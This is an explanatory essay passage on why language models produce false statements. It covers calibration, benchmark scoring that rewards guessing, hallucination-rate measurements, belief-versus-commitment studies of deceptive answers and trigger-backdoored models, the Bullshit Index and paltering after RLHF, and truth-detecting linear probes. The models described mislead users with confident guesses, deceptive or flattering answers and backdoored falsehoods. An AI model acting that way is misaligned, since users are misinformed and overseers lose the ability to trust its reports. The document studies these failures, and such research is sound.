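Multiple-choice questions bring these measures closer together. When the only possible answers are the letters A to D, the probability of the token "B" is also the probability that the model assigns to B as the answer. OpenAI tested GPT-4 this way in 2023. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning, the later training for higher scores. The later training may not have destroyed the information about which answers are likely to be right, because a model whose probabilities are all too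 high can still give higher ones to its right answers.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain separately why initial training produces false statements and why later training fails to remove them. When they asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their account of the initial training compares producing statements with sorting them. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors. We can use a model to sort this mixture by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that

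error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Training on text also tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. If a model sorts 30% of the statements wrongly and we ignore the two small terms, at least 60% of its output will be false.

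Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help it predict the next one. For such facts, the paper ties the error rate to the proportion that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

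This theorem concerns calibration to the training text, which need not match the world. Kalai and colleagues assume for simplicity that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had no separate notion of truth and counted a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it. By that standard, a model that repeated the rival's lie from a forum in its training data would not be hallucinating.

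The theorem also does not make false statements inevitable. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers could in principle use later training to make a model more like this program, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages "I don't know" answers.

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with even a tiny chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and gets 10 of them right, so it scores 70 and ranks higher, even though it has given 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no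 credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. The researchers compare the models to students who bluff in written exams, except that students also learn outside school that bluffing can embarrass them.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

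*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better to output "I don't know".

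| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

With the same penalty of 3, the model that guessed on 40 questions would fall from 70 points to −20, and the one that declined would keep its 60.

The argument shows which behaviour maximises the score, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from the scoring. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under their own rules to test this. Still, the argument weakens one inference behind premise 4. If training rewards guessing, a model can contain information that an answer is uncertain and still output it, so a confident false answer does not establish that the model lacked that information.

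### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis measures this behaviour with a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000.

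The firm calls its main measure of guessing the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest, not that 59% of all its answers are false.

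The table gives rates from two 2026 publications by Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November). Effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model produces before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
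| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% | October 2026 |

A low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon got only 58% right but fewer than 5% wrong.

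Which of these two models is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. The net score subtracts one point for each, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, and Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 67 to 54. With a penalty of 3 the two would be about level, and with a penalty of 9 Carbon would be far ahead. (This assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if the instructions announced the penalty.)

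Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer, but the formula does not include confidence. A false answer counts the same whether the model assigned it a probability of 95% or 5%, so we cannot tell from the rate alone whether a wrong answer was a guess or a confident mistake.

The figures are more informative about the answers that models withhold. Carbon got about 93% of the questions it answered right. If it had picked those questions at random, it should have been able to get about 93% of the whole test right, and no model comes close to that. So it must have declined mainly questions that it would have got wrong, and to do that it needed some information about which ones those were.

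Developers can also change the rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, while GPT-6 Astra had 51% in September 2026 with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The rate can also vary within a single model. Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Scoring has started to change too. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's overall index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. The firm's *Decision Index v2.1* includes a multiple-choice test in which models may decline to answer. Neither fully follows Kalai and colleagues' proposal to put an explicit confidence threshold in the instructions of the most widely used tests.

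### Reported belief and commitment

A single statement of confidence can conflate how likely a speaker thinks a claim is to be true with how firmly they would defend it. Sincere people usually defend a claim about as firmly as they believe it, but a liar defends a claim they think is false, as the rival would defend the story about the clinic in an argument.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate separately, after each answer, how likely the answer was to be factually correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The study calls the first rating belief (*b*) and the second commitment (*c*). The models chose from ten ordered categories, which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The gap is Γ = *c* − *b*, so a belief of 0.1 and a commitment of 0.5 give a gap of +0.4.

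The main experiments used three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Some instructions asked for correct answers and others for false ones, either stated plainly or made to seem honest. Another version also told the model to report the highest confidence it could justify. A separate model checked the reasoning and answers for attempts to mislead, not counting ordinary mistakes. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators.

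When the models were told to give a false answer, their average belief in the deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, while their commitment was usually several times higher. Telling them to sound as certain as possible raised commitment but hardly affected belief. In one set of scenarios, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 while its belief stayed below 0.1.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model told to say something false has an obvious reason to rate its answer as unlikely. The scenarios in which nobody asked for a falsehood are better evidence. They put the model under pressure, for example from conflicting goals, and some of its answers were deceptive. For Qwen and GLM, average commitment was higher than belief in every group of deceptive answers, by 0.03 to 0.31. In every group of other answers, average commitment was lower than belief, if only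 slightly.

The researchers then showed Qwen and GLM their own answers again in a new conversation, without the original instructions or ratings. The models gave the deceptive answers an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81. The low ratings therefore did not depend entirely on the original instructions. But this procedure turns the model into a reader of its own answer, much like Nisbett and Wilson's onlooker, and it cannot show that the doubt was present when the model produced the answer. Asad and colleagues also looked for a signal of deception in the model's internal activity and could recover one afterwards, but found no evidence that it was active while the model was writing. (Later experiments on internal states address this more directly.)

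Reported belief helped detect deceptive answers. When the models had no instructions to say anything false, a randomly chosen deceptive answer had a lower reported belief than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one in 86% to 88% of pairs for Qwen and 72% to 83% for GLM, compared with 50% by chance. For these models, reported belief detected deception better than the average probability of the tokens in the response did, which is a good reason to distinguish between the two kinds of confidence.

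The method failed on some models trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues write that the models behaved as though they believed the falsehoods. The training may instead have changed the models' reports of belief along with their answers and left other information intact. The reports alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

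The study warns that the ratings do not directly establish any internal belief or show that a model would keep its answer if challenged. "Commitment" here means a number that the model outputs about its answer, not an obligation to someone, as it does in discussions of accountability. Still, when annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they were more inclined to follow the one with the higher commitment in 78% of cases.

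### Whether the feeling matters

Premise 4 could mean that models lack information about how certain they should be, that they lack a habit of expressing uncertainty, or that they lack a feeling of certainty. At least some current models have the information, although it is incomplete and training can corrupt it. They can decline selectively, and some give markedly lower ratings to their own deceptive answers. The habit of expressing uncertainty varies between models and even between settings of one model, and developers can train it. It also varies among people, as the contrast between forecasters and Tetlock's experts shows. None of these experiments can detect whether a model has a feeling of certainty.

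The feeling may matter partly because doubt bothers people without anyone asking about it. Someone about to post the story about the clinic may feel uneasy, stop, and phone the clinic first. A probability inside a program affects the output only if a later step uses it. Asad and colleagues found something like this after training Qwen on unethical answers. The model still classified nearly all of its deceptive responses as deceptive when asked, but in one set of scenarios it now picked the deceptive response 74% of the time, up from 31%, when asked which response it would be more likely to give. Feelings of doubt also affect blame, because a person who had misgivings and posted anyway has ignored a warning, and it is hard to say this of a system in which nothing felt like a warning.

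However, people can also have the information without acting on it, as the experiments with accuracy reminders showed. If doubt matters because it leads to checking or silence, a rule that makes a model decline to answer below a certain confidence serves the same purpose every time. Anyone who argues that the feeling of doubt is still needed would have to explain what it adds to a system that reliably holds back when it should.

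A feeling of certainty also does not help readers, because they cannot observe it. They have only the author's stated confidence and record of being right, and they can have both for a model. Weather forecasters deserve trust because it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, whatever they feel when they say it. Misplaced certainty can also do harm. It may be why the neighbour posted the story about the clinic without rereading the notice.

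## Indifference to truth

A person can make a claim they doubt because they do not much care whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit in a 1986 essay, and many writers have since applied the term to the output of language models. On their view, the generated sentence about the clinic is bullshit rather than a lie or an honest mistake, because nothing that produced it was concerned with whether the clinic had its licence. This would provide the difference in kind that the five-step argument requires, so long as people do not produce misinformation in the same way.

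### Frankfurt's distinction

A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while Frankfurt's bullshitter ignores it. A student who has not done the reading fills an essay with whatever sounds knowledgeable, and a politician praises a town's people because audiences like to hear it. Some of what they say may be true, but they would have said it even if it were false.

Frankfurt thought that bullshitters deceive people about what they are up to, though not necessarily about the facts. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his remark that what the bullshitter "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". For example, a student who writes an essay only to get a pass mark wants the examiner to think that it reports what they have learned. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar pays attention to what the truth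 is.

Some of his own examples seem to lack this deception. When Fania Pascal was unwell, she told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She could not have known how such a dog feels, but she was surely not trying to fool him about what she was doing. If her remark counts as bullshit, then bullshit does not require any intent to deceive, and the term might apply to a system that has no intentions.

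### Soft and hard bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made this move in a 2024 paper also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and divide it into two types. Hard bullshit, like the student's essay, is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, while soft bullshit, like Pascal's remark, is not.

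"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they must match its designed purpose, which is to continue a text in a way that seems human. True sentences are often likely continuations, so the output will be right more often than chance. But human bullshitters also mix in some truth, because it makes them convincing.

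One objection is that a rock also has no intention to convey truths, yet people don't call it a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like claims about the world, and that its designers made it good at this.

Hicks and colleagues make a more tentative case for hard bullshit. One version attributes the intent to deceive to the user, such as a student who submits a generated essay without caring whether it is accurate and wants the examiner to believe that an attentive person wrote it. The other version appeals to the model's function. Training keeps whatever makes the output more convincing, much as breeders keep the animals they like, and some philosophers think that functions arising from selection are directed at goals in the way that intentions are. On this account, ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, so it misrepresents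 itself as someone with something to say. Hicks and colleagues admit that this depends on controversial views about the mind. The account also fits poorly when a chatbot's output includes a statement that it comes from a program.

The *Scientific American* article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for "bullshit" over "hallucination" because a hallucination is a lapse in something that usually works. It contrasts the model with a man who sees a dagger that is not there but whose eyesight is otherwise reliable. The model "never tries to represent the world", so its true sentences are bullshit too.

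### Whether something that cannot care can be indifferent

Several critics object that only someone capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* holds that the argument misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a system that is not an agent. Gunkel and Coghlan made a similar objection in 2025 in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the journal that published the original paper. Wyatt explains in *Output first* that even a soft bullshitter can care about the truth, while it is highly contentious whether a language model can, so the comparison may treat the model as more human than it is.

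Hicks and colleagues can reply that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, and that readers suffer the same harm whether or not the source could have cared. This reply is consistent, but it makes the label less informative. We criticise the student for ignoring a demand that applied to them. If no such demand applied to the model, the same criticism does not apply to it, though it may still apply to the developers, who could have cared and who decided what the training would reward.

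Gunkel and Coghlan also complain that the label "bullshit" covers everything a language model produces. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, ChatGPT gives a user a list of five articles that don't exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and identifies real flaws in its arguments. Both outputs are bullshit on Hicks and colleagues' account, although hardly anyone would describe the second that way.

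Wyatt therefore proposes to judge the output regardless of the process behind it. Under this proposal, a claim offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The idea builds on work by the philosopher Florian Cova, who imagines a French waiter describing a dish as the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The diner orders it and gets sardines in oil. The description is still empty talk, even though it corresponds to what is in the dish.

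Wyatt's definition separates the invented articles from the useful report, so it works well for deciding which answers to discard. But it also counts the rival's lie, the neighbour's mistake and the model's sentence as bullshit, because none of them helps someone asking whether the clinic has its licence. It therefore loses the distinction that made Frankfurt's idea relevant, and it cannot show whether models are indifferent to truth in a way that people are not.

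### Training that rewards right answers

The best-supported objection is Gunkel and Coghlan's point that models tuned for correctness do appear to track the truth. Hicks and colleagues' reply, that human bullshitters are also right more often than chance, does not fully answer this. A bullshitting student would write the same essay if the facts were different, but when training rewards only correct solutions to equations, the facts determine which outputs it reinforces.

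Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks that earlier critics, including Gunkel and Coghlan, did not fully address the argument on its own terms. Routledge's own rebuttal depends on what it means for a model to have a function. It draws on the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 account of functions, which resembles the one Fallis uses for disinformation. This account counts against Hicks and colleagues when applied to the equations. If a model produces certain solutions because correct ones earned a reward, then getting them right is one of its functions, in much the same sense in which Hicks and colleagues say its function is to sound human.

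A student who learns chemistry solely for the grade still has to learn chemistry, and Frankfurt would not call the student's exam answers bullshit. The same reasoning applies to a model trained with rewards for correct answers, even if a defender of the bullshit label could object that it tracks the truth only incidentally. A more serious limit of this training is that developers can check only some answers automatically. Nobody trains a model on the licensing history of local clinics, and success at equations does not guarantee that its answers about those clinics will be sensitive to the truth.

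### The Bullshit Index

Whether a model's statements depend on its information about the truth is something researchers can measure. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compare two quantities for each statement. The first, *p*, is the probability that the model assigns to the statement being true, which they read off its first token when they put the question as multiple choice. They call this the model's internal belief. The second, *y*, is what the model claims when it answers a user, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

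BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and *q* is the proportion of "true" claims. The quantity *r* is a correlation between belief and claim, so it runs from −1 to +1.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to statements A and B and 0.1 to C and D. The standard deviation of these probabilities is 0.4. The table shows three ways the model might answer, and in each it calls two of the four statements "true".

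| Statement | Belief | Sincere model | Lying model | Indifferent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | True | False | True |
| B | 0.9 | True | False | False |
| C | 0.1 | False | True | True |
| D | 0.1 | False | True | False |
| *r* | | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the sincere model, *r* = (0.9 − 0.1)/0.4 × 0.5 = 1. For the indifferent model, both averages are 0.5, so *r* is zero. The lying model gets an index of 0, like the sincere one. This fits Frankfurt's account, because a liar's claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest person's do. The index also distinguishes an honest error, where the model's claim matches a mistaken belief, from a claim made regardless of belief.

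However, the Bullshit Index is undefined if the model claims that all four statements are true, because μ₀ then does not exist. The index therefore cannot be calculated for a chatbot that agrees with everything, which many people would regard as a perfect bullshitter.

### What training on ratings changed

Liang and colleagues used the index to compare models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of answers. In their main test, a simulated shop, a user looks for a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant also has information about the products. Each of the 1,200 scenarios had three versions, in which the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it did not, or left this open. The table gives the proportion of answers in which Llama-3-8b, a small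 open model, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before training on ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

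The index rose a long way, but the trained model was not wholly indifferent. A wholly indifferent model would have claimed the feature equally often in all three versions, whereas the proportion still fell from 97.8% to 67.9%. It is also debatable whether the last row shows indifference, since a human salesperson who reads that a television lacks a feature and tells the customer that it has one is lying. The index cannot settle whether a particular sentence is a lie, because it measures a whole set of answers.

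The researchers also asked another language model to look for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words ("studies suggest"), unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. All four became more common in the shop after training. Paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%, while more than 80% of the answers received the top rating for satisfaction. The estimated harm that paltering did to users' choices also nearly doubled. On BullshitEval, a new set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the increases were much smaller, between 7.9% and 9.9%.

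These counts are less convincing than the figures on false claims. Human annotators hardly agreed about which answers contained bullshit, although the judging model matched the majority label in 70% to 90% of cases. Paltering is also an odd fit for the category of indifference. A speaker who misleads using only true statements has to select the right ones, which takes more attention to the truth than an ordinary lie does.

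Liang and colleagues report very high index values for two commercial models of 2024, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. (The correlations in their table, −0.48 and −0.13, do not match these values; −0.048 and −0.013 would.) But they calculated the values only from scenarios in which the product had a known flaw. A perfectly honest model would admit the flaw every time, and its index would be undefined. Because the right answer varied so little, a correlation near zero is weak evidence of indifference.

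### Rewarding the impression of knowledge

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives a general explanation for results like those in the shop. People who rate answers tend to prefer complete, polished and confident ones and to mark down "I don't know", so training favours sounding helpful over being right. DeVilling calls the outcome structural indifference because it lies in what the training rewards and does not depend on any attitude of the model. On this account, a speaker's claims are bullshit when how firmly the speaker makes them depends on the impression they make on the audience rather than on the evidence.

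In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47 PM, which looked more helpful than the accurate answer, that it could not know. It gave the accurate answer, with an apology, only after the user objected that it had no access to a clock.

DeVilling also argues that good calibration would not solve the problem. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 50 answers at 70% confidence gets 15 wrong, and if every answer takes the form "The answer is X", users have no warning. DeVilling proposes changing the wording with the model's confidence, so that only answers above 90% are stated without qualification.

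The account of the incentive is plausible, and the shop experiment supports it, but DeVilling overstates it in writing that truth has no influence on the reward. Raters notice some errors and mark them down, and training on answers that a program can check rewards accuracy directly. The shop experiment rewarded models only for users' immediate satisfaction, before the users could find out what they had bought, so it does not show that all training on ratings makes models indifferent to truth.

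### Tests on newer models

In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), Morales, Dominik and colleagues tried to induce indifference to truth by prompting. They told three open models to answer 210 multiple-choice questions as a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", meaning someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. They then counted the reasoning tokens each model wrote before answering. They expected the bullshitter to need the least reasoning, because it would not have to work out the right answer.

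GPT-OSS-120B wrote about half as much reasoning when telling the truth as in either of the other roles, and Qwen-3.5-9b wrote 75% less as a truth-teller than as a bullshitter. The bullshitters' accuracy also did not match indifference to truth, which should produce about 25% correct answers when there are four options. Gemma-4-e4b was right 11.9% of the time, Qwen 41.2% and GPT-OSS 76.1%. A fixed preference for certain letters might explain part of this, but Gemma was probably avoiding the correct answer, which requires information about which answer is correct.

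The models were playing a role, so these results do not show how indifferent they are to the truth in ordinary use. In some of its reasoning, Qwen considered what a bullshitter would do and whether the instruction was a test. The experiment does suggest that ignoring the truth is not the easy default one would expect from Hicks and colleagues' account.

Two other studies from 2026 offer indirect evidence. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) tested how models respond when a user disputes an answer. Models generally accepted correct rebuttals, and stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to abandon a right answer when the rebuttal was wrong. If only the user's approval mattered, models should accept both kinds of rebuttal equally often. By contrast, *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluated models for government use in Dutch, found that GPT-5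 scored highest of all the models on factual accuracy and lowest on honesty. Across all the models the two scores rose together slightly, so the GPT-5 result does not reflect a general pattern, but it suggests that making a model more knowledgeable will not by itself make it more honest.

### People who do not care either

People are also often indifferent to truth. In January 2023, Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* suggested that ChatGPT's tendency to bullshit might be "all-too-human", because people seldom admit ignorance in conversation. Psychologists had already been studying human bullshit for years, and Liang and colleagues list several types they describe. People bullshit to impress or persuade others, to evade questions, and to make social life easier by exaggerating and joking.

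Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, used statistical analysis to look for features of ChatGPT's writing in human political and workplace language. A shared style is weak evidence of shared indifference to truth, since a conscientious official can also write in clichés. Incentives are a better point of comparison. A salesperson on commission earns the same from a happy customer whether that customer is misinformed or well informed, at least until customers complain. This is a human example of DeVilling's structural indifference.

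People's indifference to truth also varies with circumstances, as a model's does. Accuracy reminders made people more careful about sharing false news, and developers can train a model to withhold answers that are probably wrong. But a salesperson paid on commission can also feel ashamed and start checking claims without any change to the commission. It is unclear whether a model could do anything comparable, and its training usually has to change before it becomes more careful.

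Indifference to truth is a problem for premise 2, which holds that a human author chooses whether to mislead. A bullshitter has made no such choice about the facts, but people still blame them. Of the four authors in the clinic example, the rival and the neighbour belong together because both responded to what they believed about the licence, even though the rival concealed it and the neighbour reported it. The user who reposted the story without forming a view of it belongs with the bullshitters. Where the model belongs depends on how it produced the sentence. It resembles the neighbour if it searched the licensing register and misread an entry, and the user who reposted if it filled a gap with a likely-sounding month.

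## Whether a model says what it represents as false

The rival who posted the story about the clinic knew that it was false. A language model could do the same only if it had something like a belief that contradicted what it wrote. Without such a belief, it could not lie. It also could not choose to mislead anyone, because that choice requires taking something to be false. Before researchers can test for such a belief, they have to decide what would count as one in a program.

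### Two accounts of belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can explain a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict what it will do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt this view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* and describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. If we know that someone wants to stay dry and believes it is raining, we can expect them to take an umbrella.

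What a model believes can be studied by experiment. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from their responses to varied prompts and tested whether this helped predict their behaviour. In the settings tested, "belief" was a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models would do.

Other philosophers think a belief must be an internal representation, a state inside the system that carries information about what is true and guides what the system does. Someone who accepts the intentional stance can treat such a state as good evidence of belief without requiring it. Neither account requires a belief to involve any experience. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing to models "lean" beliefs, which are defined by what they do and may lack the experience that accompanies human belief.

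In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reject the sceptics' argument that a model cannot have beliefs because it was trained only to predict text. They argue that what a system is trained to do does not determine how the system does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. This argument shows that models could have beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

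### Four conditions for an internal belief

Economists can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by letting the person pick one and paying a dollar if it is true. This doesn't work on a model, which cannot receive the dollar and whose answer may not be affected by the offer. But researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them and restart the program from the same state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes examining the model's internal representations, and gives four conditions for belief that a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

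| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on subjects the model should know about | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | Its verdicts are logically consistent and survive rephrasing | It marks both "The clinic has a licence" and "The clinic has no licence" as true |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects | The method works for cities but not for clinics |
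| Use | The model uses it to determine what to output | Changing it makes no difference to any answer |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though people have false beliefs. They compare finding a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We have to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before we can work out what else they believe. Uniformity is a practical requirement. If a model tracked the truth differently for every subject, it might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would not know where to look for them.

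Whether a model uses a representation to produce its output is the hardest condition to test. Researchers can alter the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model represents the claim as false, and see whether it stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. But a belief does not determine an output by itself, because true beliefs help liars mislead people and also help honest speakers inform them.

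### How a linear probe works

The usual tool for finding such representations is a linear probe, the same kind of classifier that Kwon used to recover what a user wanted. Researchers build one to detect truth in four steps:

1. They collect sentences that they can confidently label as true or false, on subjects that the model should know about.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record its activations, the numbers that the model computes along the way. They often take these from the last word, because information in these models flows only forwards and earlier words have not received the whole sentence.
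3. They fit a classifier to some of the sentences. It sees only the activations and the label, never the text.
4. They test the classifier on sentences it was not fitted to, ideally on a different subject or in a different form.

For a sentence with activations **h**, the probe calculates

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

Fitting adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that *p* is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. Suppose there are only two activations, the weights are 2 and −1, and *b* is 0. A sentence with activations 1.5 and 1 scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, which gives *p* = 0.88. A sentence with activations 0.5 and 3 scores 2 × 0.5 − 3 = −2, which gives *p* = 0.12. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

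The value of *p* is the probe's estimate, not the model's own confidence, because fitting penalises the probe for bad probabilities and leaves the model unchanged. A successful probe shows only that a classifier can recover the label from information in the activations. The model might never use that information, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein include use as a separate condition.

### Early probes and the negation test

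Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a probe that needs no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave the model pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and fitted the probe to make this quantity small:

(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probe's values for the two statements. The first term is zero when they add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite claims should. The second term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, because it is 0.25 for a pair of 0.5s but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. The probe was often more than 80% accurate, and tended to be slightly more accurate than the model's own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while outputting that it was false. But Burns and colleagues did not test the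 method on models that were lying.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 sentences labelled true or false, covering six subjects such as animals and inventions. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, and the probes again performed well.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this work on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added a test in which they negated some of the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers of the model. Guessing would score about 50%.

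| Subject | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after training on negations from the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that detected truth should have worked on both the original sentences and those with "not" added. These probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. The method of Burns and colleagues did no better. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, reports that the method's accuracy on LLaMA 30b was between 50% and 57%.

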